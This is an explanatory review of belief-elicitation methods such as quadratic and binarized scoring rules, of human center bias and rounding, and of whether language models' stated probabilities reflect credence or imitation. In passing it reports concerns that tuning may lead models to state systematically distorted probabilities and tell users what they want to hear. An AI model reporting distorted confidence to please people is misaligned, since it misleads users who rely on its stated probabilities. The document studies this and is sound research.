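# Human-like biases in the probabilities language models report: imitation or credence?

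## Background: asking for a probability and paying for the answer

Belief elicitation is any procedure for getting someone to state how probable they think something is. Economists use it in laboratory experiments, often with a payment that depends on the answer and on what then happens. Researchers now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely it is that an answer is right, that a patient has heart disease, or that the next ball drawn will be red. A language model works by continuing the text it receives, and it will continue such a question with a number. The numbers people give have some regular quirks, and models' numbers can have much the same ones. It is unsettled whether this resemblance reflects anything like uncertainty in the model or only its training on text that people wrote.

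### Credences and reports

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 that it will be late.

The traditional way to explain why a credence is 0.8 rather than 0.7 is through betting. A person with a credence of 0.8 that the train will be late should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. This works as a first approximation, but a very confident person who hates gambling might refuse the ticket even at $20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* adds that people can have reasons to bet against their real opinion, and that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so betting prices depend on what money means to people as well as on what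 they believe.

The economist Healy uses a cleaner definition in *Incentive Compatible Belief Elicitation*. A person has credence *p* in an event if they would be equally happy with a ticket that pays $8 if the event happens and a ticket that pays $8 with probability *p*. Both tickets pay the same prize, so how much the holder values it should not affect *p*.

A report is the probability that a person (or a model) states. It may differ from the credence, and the experimenter normally sees only the report. Experimenters can get around this by fixing the probability in advance. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes an experiment in which a computer screen shows a red urn and a blue urn and tells the participant the chance, in tenths, that the draw will select the red one. The participant then moves a slider between 0 and 100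 percent to say how likely red is. Economists call the announced chance an induced prior. If it is 8 in 10, a participant who has understood the setup should have a credence of 0.8, and any other report needs explaining.

Elicitation matters because nobody knows the right answer outside such setups. Economists ask people what they expect because choices alone often don't reveal it. A person who refuses to lend money, for example, may expect the borrower to default or may dislike risk. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, describe laboratory methods as a way to make beliefs observable.

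People have no incentive to report a probability accurately if they gain nothing by it, as Hossain and Okui (2009) point out in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. Payment creates an incentive, but it can easily be the wrong one, since people who care about the money will report whatever earns the most. Economists therefore look for *proper* payment rules, under which a person always does best, by their own valuation of the uncertain payment, to report their actual credence.

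### The quadratic scoring rule

The obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the experimenter pays *r* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *r* dollars if it doesn't, where *r* is the reported probability. A person with credence 0.8 expects to receive 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.2 + 0.6*r* dollars. This is largest when *r* = 1, so the person maximizes their expected payment by reporting certainty, as does anyone with a credence above one half.

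The quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, repairs this by penalizing the square of the error. With payments in dollars, the person receives

1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens,

1 − *r*² if it does not.

A person with credence *p* expects to receive

*G*(*r*) = *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²].

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to *r* and set the result to zero:

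2*p*(1 − *r*) − 2(1 − *p*)*r* = 0.

The terms in *pr* cancel, leaving *r* = *p*. The second derivative is −2, so this is the only maximum. A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average payment, therefore does best by reporting exactly what they believe.

Rearranging the expected payment shows something that the derivative hides:

*G*(*r*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

A person who misreports loses, on average, the square of the distance between the report and their credence. If the most they can earn is a dollar, a report that is off by 0.1 costs them one cent. Honest reporting therefore earns the most, but the penalty for a small misreport is so slight that a dislike of risk, a liking for round numbers or boredom can easily change the report.

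The proof also assumes risk neutrality. Holt (2026) points out in *Belief elicitation and learning* that a person who dislikes risk can avoid it entirely by reporting 0.5, which pays 75 cents whatever happens.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule to address that problem. It keeps the two quadratic formulas but uses their results as the chances of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error of the report is smaller than that number. If someone reports a probability of 0.8 for red and red comes up, the squared error is 0.04, so they win 96 percent of the time.

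With this method, the participant either wins the prize or doesn't, so how much they would value an intermediate sum no longer matters. Anyone who prefers winning to losing should want the highest overall chance of winning, and the calculation above shows which report gives it.

The table shows this calculation for an induced prior of 0.8. The middle columns give the chances of winning $8 that Danz and colleagues showed their participants, and the last column is the average of those chances, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2.

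| Report on red | Chance of prize if red (%) | Chance of prize if blue (%) | Overall chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Lowering the report from 0.8 to 0.7 loses five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue. Red is four times as likely, so the change lowers the expected score, but it can look like a good trade to someone who overlooks the odds. The rule therefore relies on participants combining the two chances correctly. Healy notes that much of the experimental evidence on whether people do this is discouraging, though scoring rules are something of an exception.

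The experimenter can avoid the arithmetic by showing the participant a list of a hundred rows. On each row, the participant chooses between "$8 if the urn is red" and "$8 with a chance of *k* percent", with *k* running from 1 to 100. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays according to the ticket chosen on it. The row where the participant switches from the first ticket to the second gives their credence, by the same two-ticket definition. If they lie, the only possible effect is that they get the ticket they like less.

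Human reports differ from credences or induced priors in some recurring ways. *Center bias* means that reports lie closer to 50 percent than the known probability does, as Danz and colleagues found among students who could see the payment schedule. *Round-number reporting* means that reports bunch on multiples of five or ten. *Hedging* means moving a report away from one's credence to reduce a possible loss. The terms overlap. A person who reports 70 percent on an induced prior of 80 percent shows center bias, has picked a round number, and may have been hedging. But hedging is a motive, while the other two are patterns that can be seen in the data without knowing their cause.

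### Where a model's number comes from

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are often smaller than a word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same process generates both the words and the numbers in the output.

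Suppose the text so far describes the two urns, gives the 80 percent prior and ends with "The chance that the urn is red, in percent, is". For illustration, the model might give the token "80" a probability of 0.55, the token "70" a probability of 0.25, and spread the rest over other tokens. If the software draws the next token at random from these probabilities, about one run in four will produce a report of 70. The 0.25 is a token probability, which is the probability that "70" comes next in the text. The reported 70 percent is the probability that the urn is red, and researchers call it verbalized confidence because the model writes it out in its answer. One could also ask the model to name the urn and look up the probability it assigns to the token "red", which might be 0.97. These figures need not agree, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, should count as the model's credence.

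Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering. If that reasoning contains "the prior is 8 in 10", the token "80" becomes a very likely continuation, so the reported probability depends partly on what the model happened to write in its reasoning.

Verbalized confidence tends to cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected it from six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of the answers, on a scale with 101 whole numbers.

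Developers train a model in two stages, and both affect the probabilities it reports. They first train a *base model*, which learns only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. That text includes weather forecasts, betting columns, medical advice and, presumably, many papers on experimental economics. If the prompt looks like the transcript of a laboratory session, a good prediction is whatever a participant would probably have said, including any quirks. Developers then train the same network further, on examples of helpful answers and on ratings of its output, to get a *tuned model*, which follows instructions and answers questions. Nearly all the models that the public uses are tuned. This second stage changes which numbers a model writes, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it may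 teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. They also raise the more basic worry that a stated probability may be a piece of text with no connection to anything else the model does.

### Paying a model

Scoring rules assume that the person reporting a probability wants the money. A student in a laboratory leaves with the $8, but a researcher who runs the same experiment on a language model usually just states in the prompt that there will be a payment. The model has no way to keep the money, and in most setups nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Yamin and colleagues argue that the theory of scoring rules needs an assumption about preferences, such as that more money is better, and that this assumption is hard to justify for a language model.

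Promising a model payment apparently does very little on tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or solving small Sudoku grids, and in some conditions promised money for each correct answer. The promise had no detectable effect, although accuracy had plenty of room to improve (it averaged 25 percent on the Sudokus). In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported much the same for tips and threats on difficult academic benchmarks, but accuracy on single questions sometimes rose or fell a lot.

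Payment sentences could still affect the results of a belief experiment, because models respond to a promise of money as text. The promise won't help a model solve a Sudoku that is beyond its ability, but any model can write 70 instead of 80. There is some evidence that promises change what models write when ability isn't the limit. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward" in front of tasks for five older models. The models then rated their own motivation higher and picked the rewarded task more often when they had a choice, but their work did not uniformly improve.

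Yamin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of a scoring rule stated in words. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, once plainly and once with a statement that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the statement shifted reports about as much as simply asking again did. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, it shifted them considerably more. The null result for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 is ambiguous, since it could mean that they ignored the statement or that they were already giving their best estimates.

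In principle, developers can give a model real stakes by building a scoring rule into training, so that the score changes the model itself, or into the task, so that a bad report puts the model at a disadvantage later. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that, in six simulated tasks, incentives that changed the rewards, such as a penalty in a bargaining game, shaped behavior, while prompts that only restated a goal the model already had had almost no effect. Most belief experiments on language models have only described the stakes in words, so their results don't show how a model would report if the stakes were real.

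For example, a researcher tells a model that the chance of the red urn is 80 percent, promises it a prize under the binarized rule, and asks how likely red is. The model answers 70. A student who gave that answer might be hedging, or might have been confused by the payment table. The model has nothing to lose, and the right answer is in the prompt. It is unclear how to tell whether the missing ten points reflect some uncertainty of the model's own, a habit picked up from the way people report probabilities, or something else, such as a token that happens to be common in that position.

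## What people do in belief-elicitation experiments

Many students misreport a chance they have been told, for example by answering 70 when the announced chance is 80 percent. Danz and colleagues recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh for the task with the red and blue urns, and announced a chance of 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent for the red one. Each participant played ten rounds for $8 prizes under the binarized scoring rule, and the experimenters told them that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning.

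In every round, participants also made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Hardly anyone gets these exactly right, because they require Bayes's rule. The first guess only requires reading a number off the screen, so it is the cleanest test of whether people report what they have just learned.

### What the payment details do

Danz and colleagues kept the task and the payment rule fixed and varied what participants knew about the payment, with about 60 students in each group. One group had full details. Two lines under the slider showed the exact chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue, and both updated as the slider moved. A second group saw no numbers. A third had the full details plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. A fourth read a short description of the procedure, without numbers. The last group started with no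 numbers but learned after each round the chance of winning that its guesses had produced.

In the table, a report counts as false if it differs at all from the announced chance. The first three columns of figures cover priors of 20, 30, 70 and 80 percent, and the last covers the prior of 50 percent.

| What participants knew | False reports (%) | Moved toward 50 (%) | Moved toward nearer extreme (%) | False reports at a prior of 50 (%) |
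|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Full details and calculator | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 21.6 |
| Description only | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| No details | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 23.7 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 | 25.5 |

With full payment details, more than half of the reports on priors other than 50 were false, and 85 percent of participants gave at least one false report in ten rounds. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, so they weren't slips of the mouse. The task itself seems to cause some false reporting, because about a fifth of reports were false even when participants saw no payment figures, but those errors had no particular direction. Payment details raised the share of reports that moved toward 50 from 5.8 to 28.3 percent, while the rise in reports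 toward the nearer extreme was too small to distinguish from chance.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in their *Online Appendices*, estimated the pull toward 50 percent by treating each report as a weighted average of the prior and 50. The weight on 50 was 0.22 with full details and 0.03, not statistically different from zero, without them. The weight also grew with the prior's distance from 50, from 0.15 for priors of 30 and 70 percent to 0.29 for priors of 20 and 80. On these estimates, a prior of 70 produces an average report of about 67 and a prior of 80 produces one of about 71, so a ten-point difference in priors becomes a difference of about four points in reports.

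The group that learned from feedback complicates this account. Its false reports doubled over the session, and Danz and colleagues take this as further evidence that payment details cause center bias. Yet more than half of the increase consisted of reports that moved toward the nearer extreme. Learning the payoffs round by round clearly disturbed people's reports, but it mostly didn't pull them to the center. (Each of those rows covers only two rounds, so the figures are noisy.)

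### Why people give up a percentage point

If the prior probability of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers a participant's chance of winning by five percentage points if the outcome is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. Weighted by the probabilities of red and blue, this is a loss of four points and a gain of three, so the net loss is one percentage point, or eight cents in expected winnings from an $8 prize.

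Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that every rule that rewards honest reports must involve this lopsided trade. If red is four times as likely as blue, a small step away from the honest report has to change the payoff on blue about four times as much as the payoff on red. Otherwise some other report would pay more on average.

The calculator combines the two chances for participants. With it, the pull toward 50 disappeared, although many reports were still false. Danz and colleagues use the differences between groups to divide up the false reports under full details. They attribute 38 percent to the task itself, about 25 percent to a failure to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37 percent to some other feature of the incentives. This is rough subtraction, and it assumes that the calculator fixed the arithmetic problem for everyone who had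 it, which it probably didn't. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers gained more from the calculator, so some of the last 37 percent may also come from arithmetic errors.

Hedging is the most obvious explanation for the rest. Danz and colleagues tested for it without asking about beliefs. They showed 162 people the eleven pairs of winning chances that underlie the scoring rule, told them that the red chance would count with probability 20 percent (or 30 percent), and let them pick a pair. At 20 percent, 50.6 percent of people chose a pair that was flatter than the best one, meaning that it corresponded to a report closer to the center, and 19.8 percent chose a steeper one. At 30 percent, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 percent. Because nobody had to report a belief, the preference for flatter pairs can't be a distorted belief report, though it could still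 be a mistake in arithmetic.

Some participants knew they were misreporting. One explained afterwards that a report of 50 gives a 75 percent chance of winning the prize whichever urn comes up, and that they had mostly stayed near 50. When asked whether they had always given their most accurate guess, 70 percent of the full-details group said yes, compared with 85 percent of those who had seen no numbers.

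A bias of this size can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues reran Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 experiment, in which men were more confident than women about their rank in an arithmetic contest. When participants saw no payment details, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When participants saw them, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Men had more extreme beliefs, so the pull toward the center affected them more. A researcher with only the second set of data would conclude that men and women were about equally confident.

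### Risk aversion

Before the binarized rule, economists had a standard explanation for reports near 50 percent: people dislike risk, and under the quadratic scoring rule a report near the center is the safe one. Suppose a person has credence *p* and values money by a function *u*. They receive *A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the event happens and *B* = 1 − *r*² dollars if it doesn't, so they choose the report *r* that maximizes

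*p* · *u*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*B*).

Differentiating with respect to *r* and setting the result to zero gives

*p* · *u*′(*A*) · 2(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) · *u*′(*B*) · 2*r*,

which rearranges to

*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*u*′(*A*)/*u*′(*B*)].

The left side is the odds in the report, and the first factor on the right is the odds in the credence. The second factor is the value of an extra cent if the event happens, divided by its value if the event doesn't happen. For a risk-neutral person this factor is 1, so the report matches the credence. An extra cent is worth less to a risk-averse person when they have more money. If they think the event is likely, an honest report would leave them richer if it happens than if it doesn't, so the factor is below 1 and their report moves toward one half. At a credence of one half, the two payments are equal, so the report is also one half.

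Take the square root as the value of money, *u*(*x*) = √*x*. Then *u*′(*A*)/*u*′(*B*) = √(*B*/*A*), and for a credence of 0.8 the equation becomes

*r*/(1 − *r*) = 4 × √[(1 − *r*²)/(1 − (1 − *r*)²)].

The solution is a report of about 0.74. Compared with an honest report, it earns this person roughly three cents less if the event happens (93 instead of 96) and ten cents more if it doesn't (46 instead of 36). With a credence of 0.7, the same person would report about 0.65. Square-root utility implies quite a strong dislike of risk for such small sums, since someone with these preferences would be equally happy with 25 cents for certain and a coin flip for a dollar.

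This can't explain the urn results, because the shape of *u* doesn't affect the best report under the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues also measured each participant's risk attitude with a series of choices between sure sums and gambles, and found that it predicted neither false reports nor center bias in any group. They then tested the quadratic rule itself online. Payment details again raised the share of false reports on priors other than 50, from 25.6 to 39.2 percent, and risk attitude again predicted nothing, though they say they cannot rule it out as a cause.

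Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found contrary evidence on the quadratic rule. They gave 120 students in Melbourne urns with known proportions of red balls and assigned half of the students to each rule. For urns that weren't evenly split, honest reports would have been 0.325 away from one half on average. Risk-averse students' reports were only 0.19 away under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.25 under the binarized rule. Risk-neutral students' reports did not differ significantly between the rules (0.26 under the quadratic and 0.23 under the binarized). Under the binarized rule, risk attitude made no detectable difference, as Danz and colleagues also found.

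So risk aversion probably adds some center bias when people are paid in money. But in Erkal and colleagues' data, reports fell well short of 0.325 in every group, including people who don't mind risk, and the bias shared by all groups needs another explanation.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The evidence that center bias depends on payment details comes mostly from one laboratory. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias. Their reanalysis makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

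Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that would have tested this. Lehmann planned to recruit 140 people at a conference, ask them about outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate, and show half of them the payment details. The registry entry lists data collection as complete with a final sample of eight people, too few to settle the question, and links to no results.

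Healy and Kagel have more data, and their results look quite different. They asked students at Ohio State University for the chance of drawing a red ball from a jar in which 12 of the 20 balls were red. Under the binarized rule, 96.6 percent answered exactly 60, and 92.1 percent did so when they had no payment details. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8 and 93.7 percent. They also tried a payment rule that rewards exaggeration, under which anyone who thinks red is more likely than not should report 100, and 89.8 percent still answered 60.

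Healy and Kagel also had students work in pairs and checked the pairs' chat logs for signs of deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs at least once submitted a number that differed from the belief they had stated to each other, mostly on hard questions. They conclude that people who misreport are usually confused and that few are trying to game the payment.

They suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused the bias. A slider makes it hard to hit an exact number, and the winning chances change with every movement, which may distract people from the prior. Imprecision can't fully explain the bias, because the group without payment details used the same slider and showed no center bias. Danz and colleagues also repeated their count with an allowance of five points either way, and the gap remained, at 40.6 percent false reports with full details and 14.7 percent without.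 Distraction is a more plausible explanation. Healy and Kagel ran their own online version with about 100 people in each of five conditions and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. But they changed several things at once, including the participants, the illustrations and the size of the payments.

Their easy questions also had answers of 50 and 60 percent. Center bias in Pittsburgh was strongest at 20 and 80, and 60 is only 10 points from 50. So I wouldn't expect the jar question to show much center bias, even if it were there.

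*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule with asking without any payment for accuracy, and with a mechanism in which participants name the lowest winning chance they would accept in place of a bet on the event. Both payment methods took people longer and felt harder, and neither improved accuracy on average. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research blog, the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than asking without payment for accuracy, and good numeracy didn't prevent them. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy on known probabilities. Neither result favors the binarized rule, and the later one fits the Pittsburgh finding that explaining the incentives can make reports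 worse.

### Is the bias in the belief or in the report?

Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* that some people never believe the announced number, rather than believing it and reporting something else. In their experiment in Jena, Germany, 379 participants bid in an auction against a computer, knowing that its bid was equally likely to be any whole number in a range, such as 1 to 100. After bidding, they divided 100 percentage points among five equal slices of the range. The correct answer was 20 for each slice, but 72.6 percent of participants gave something else. The average answers, from the lowest slice to the highest, were about 14, 23, 28, 21 and 14.

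Payment under the quadratic rule can't easily explain this peak. Judging by the formula above, a risk-averse person with equal credences has no reason to report unequal ones. One with unequal credences will report flatter ones, so the true beliefs would be at least as peaked as the reports. Crosetto and colleagues also worked out how participants would report if they used the belief question to insure against losing the auction. Only 7 of the 379 participants fit that pattern exactly, and 13 fit a loose version of it.

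They then looked for signs that people acted on the beliefs they reported. Participants who put more weight on high bids by the computer tended to bid higher themselves. About 65 percent also gave a probability of winning the auction that was consistent with their five numbers. Crosetto and colleagues conclude that most of the peaked reports may well reflect genuine beliefs, though they call this evidence indicative. But participants bid before reporting their beliefs, so some may have chosen beliefs that justified their bids. The consistency test is also lenient because it allows any distribution of belief within a slice.

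Even if Crosetto and colleagues are right about the auction, their finding doesn't transfer easily to the urns. Although the two patterns have similar names, the auction participants moved away from equal probabilities, toward the middle of a range of outcomes, while the Pittsburgh students moved toward equal probabilities. An urn that is either red or blue has no middle outcome. A general liking for equal probabilities would have made the auction reports more accurate.

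*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2019) offers an account that fits the urn results better. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about what their own best answer is. In the paper's model, people who aren't sure how to turn the information into an answer mix what they worked out with a default, which is 50:50 for a two-way question. The more they doubt themselves, the more weight they give the default. Enke and Graeber measured this doubt directly and found that people who reported more of it gave answers closer to the middle when they valued gambles, updated beliefs and answered survey questions about the economy. They also manipulated both the doubt and the location of the default, so their evidence is causal as well as correlational.

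On this account, belief and report can't be cleanly separated for difficult problems, because the person may have no precise credence for the report to differ from. But the urn question isn't difficult. The payment table contains no information about which urn the computer picked, so it shouldn't change anyone's credence that the urn is red (unless it makes them distrust the experimenter). Yet it changed the reports a great deal, so I think most of the Pittsburgh center bias is in the reports rather than in people's credences. It is unclear whether people shade their answers on purpose or just become unsure which answer is best once they see the table, and both probably happen.

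### Round numbers

People may also report a probability that differs from their credence because they round, even when they aren't trying to reduce a loss. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) examines answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of events such as living to a certain age. Answers in the middle of the scale were mostly multiples of five, while answers near the ends were more often given to the nearest percent, such as 1 or 99.

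People also differ in how coarsely they round, and Manski and Molinari infer how much each person rounds from their other answers. Someone who answers 40 and elsewhere uses numbers like 37 and 62 probably means 40. If they only ever answer 0, 50 or 100, a 50 could stand for anything from about 25 to 75 and shouldn't be treated as a precise credence. A 50 may sometimes just mean "no idea", and Healy and Kagel note that people who aren't paid for accuracy give more of these default answers.

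Rounding is a poor explanation of the center bias in Pittsburgh. The priors there were all multiples of ten, so someone who rounds to fives or tens would report them exactly. Someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 would round a prior of 70 to 50 but a prior of 80 to 100. The data instead show the strongest pull toward the center at 80.

Under the quadratic rule, rounding to the nearest ten moves a report by at most five points, which costs at most a quarter of a cent when the maximum payment is a dollar. If credences are spread evenly over the scale, the average cost is under a tenth of a cent. Rounding to 0, 50 or 100 instead raises the average cost to about two cents, 25 times as much.

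Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into broad bins, including those that match the verbal categories recommended to US intelligence analysts, such as "likely" and "very likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, so at least some of the detail in the forecasters' numbers was informative, and people lose it when they round their reports.

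## Theory: what each explanation predicts

If a model is told that the chance of the red urn is 80 percent and reports 70 percent, it could have arrived at that number in at least five ways.

The simplest explanation is that the model is uncertain. Some state of the network works like a credence of about 0.7, and the answer expresses it. Alternatively, the model copies how people report probabilities. It has learned from its training text to shift its answers toward 50 and to prefer multiples of ten, and nothing in the network works like uncertainty about the urn.

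A third possibility is hedging: the prompt describes a payment, and the model calculates from the terms that a lower number would limit the loss if the urn is blue. A fourth is trained caution, which comes from the tuning stage. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes that stage as making models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear. If the people who rate answers prefer ones that don't take sides, a tuned model may learn to write 50 percent where a person would decline to judge, and 70 could be a partial move toward 50 for the same reason. Finally, the model may have misread the prompt or made an arithmetic mistake.

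### Why one report can't identify the cause

A small formula, which adds rounding to the weighted average that Danz and colleagues used, shows the difficulty. Let *c* be the credence, *r* the report, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much the credence counts in the report:

*r* = round(*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5)

Here "round" means rounding to the nearest ten percentage points. With *w* = 1 there is no center bias, and with *w* = 0 every report is 0.5. Ignoring rounding, a report of 0.7 means that *w* × (*c* − 0.5) = 0.2, which is true for many pairs of *w* and *c*.

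| Credence *c* | Weight *w* that gives exactly 0.70 | Weights that give 0.70 after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

A model that is certain of red and has a weight of 0.4 reports 70, and so does an unbiased model with a credence of 0.7. Economists call this an identification problem. Asking the same question a thousand times makes the average report more precise but doesn't solve the problem, because it still gives one equation with two unknowns, the credence and the weight.

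An induced prior helps because it supplies *c*. If the credence is 80% and the report is 70%, *w* is about two thirds. But *w* measures only the size of the pull toward 50%, not its cause, because copying, hedging and caution would all lower it. The formula is also too simple even for people, since the Pittsburgh students' weight on 50% grew as the prior moved away from the center.

Averages create a further ambiguity. Suppose a model reports 80 in two thirds of its runs and 50 in the rest. Its average report is 70, the same as if it had reported 70 every time. A model that sometimes refuses to judge and reports 50 can therefore look identical, in a table of means, to one that always hedges a little.

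### What should move the report

The explanations differ in which changes to the prompt should matter.

| Explanation | Should move the report | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty | Evidence about the event | Payment terms, who is supposed to be answering |
| Copied reporting | Cues that a human is answering, such as a laboratory transcript | Facts that the model has learned but the typical respondent hasn't |
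| Hedging | Payoffs | Rewording that leaves the payoffs alone |
| Trained caution | Sensitive content, such as an election or a diagnosis | Payoffs, and numbers attached to neutral content |
| Error | Room to write out the working, difficulty of the sum | Payoffs that don't complicate the sum |

The two explanations' predictions are less distinct than in this table, because a model that imitates people well reacts to most of the things people react to. Suppose the prompt adds that someone drew a ball from the selected urn, and that the red urn is twice as likely as the blue one to yield a ball of that color. The odds on the red urn rise from 4:1 to 8:1, so the credence should rise from 0.80 to about 0.89. A model with its own credence should report a higher number, but so should a model that only predicts what a student would write, since students also raise their answers when the evidence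 favors the red urn.

Evidence separates the two only where the model has learned something that the typical respondent hasn't. Take the probability that two small states signed an obscure treaty before 1750. If the network has stored the date, its own credence should be near 0 or 1, while an ordinary person's answer would be somewhere in the middle. (If the prompt implies that a historian is answering, the contrast disappears.)

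Shading reports in response to payoffs doesn't distinguish hedging from copying either. Students shaded their reports when they could see the payment table, so a model that copies them faithfully would too. The two explanations predict different reports when people don't give the report that pays best. For example, under a rule that rewards exaggeration, a model that maximizes its expected payment should report 100 when the chance is 60 percent. Most of Healy and Kagel's students didn't, so a model that copies them shouldn't either.

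A lopsided rule gives a sharper contrast. Suppose the prompt promises 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the urn is red and 1 − 2*r*² if it is blue, so that overstating red costs twice as much as before. For a risk-neutral respondent with credence *p*, setting the derivative of the expected payment to zero gives

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/[2(1 − *p*)].

At a credence of 0.8 the best report is 0.67, which looks like ordinary center bias. At a credence of 0.5 the best report is 0.33, which a pull toward 0.5 cannot produce because the reporting formula leaves a credence of 0.5 unchanged.

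If the bias comes from caution, the model should give answers of exactly 50, mostly on sensitive subjects. Caution is a weak explanation for an answer of 70 to a question about which urn a computer picked, because that question isn't sensitive. It could still apply if tuning taught the model to be noncommittal about probabilities in general, but then the bias should also appear when the prompt doesn't mention payment.

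Letting a model reason before it reports a probability can move the report in either direction. Reasoning should reduce mistakes, so if the report rises from 70 to 80, the original 70 was probably an error. But hedging also requires arithmetic, and a model can use its reasoning to compare payoffs. If reasoning lowers the report from 80 to 70, and only when the prompt contains a payment table, hedging is the better guess.

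Reasoning can also change the credence itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models, Gemma 12b and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, such as how likely it was that a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. They then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which passage came before. On such a question, one passage may bring up considerations that another misses, so the answers ought to differ, unlike when the prior is announced and there are no such considerations to find.

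### What an induced prior leaves open

Telling a model that an event has an 8 in 10 chance mostly rules out its own uncertainty as the explanation if it reports a different number, though some doubts can remain.

The model might doubt the announcement. If it gives 90 percent to the prompt being truthful, and would otherwise consider red and blue equally likely, its credence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. For its credence to fall to 0.70, it would have to give a one-in-three chance to the announcement being uninformative, which is a lot of doubt about a simple statement. The model might also be unsure which urn the number refers to. A one-in-six chance of having swapped red and blue also brings its credence to 0.70. Doubts of this kind could easily explain a report that is two or three points off, but are unlikely to explain one that is ten points off.

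A less familiar doubt is whether the urn exists. In the Pittsburgh experiment a computer selected one, but a researcher who gives the experiment to a model often only describes the selection. The question then has an answer only within the story, which stipulates an 80 percent chance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. So the text that fixes the credence may also prompt the model to write as a laboratory participant would. An induced prior leaves less room for genuine uncertainty, but it does not rule out copying and may even encourage it.

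### When a state counts as a belief

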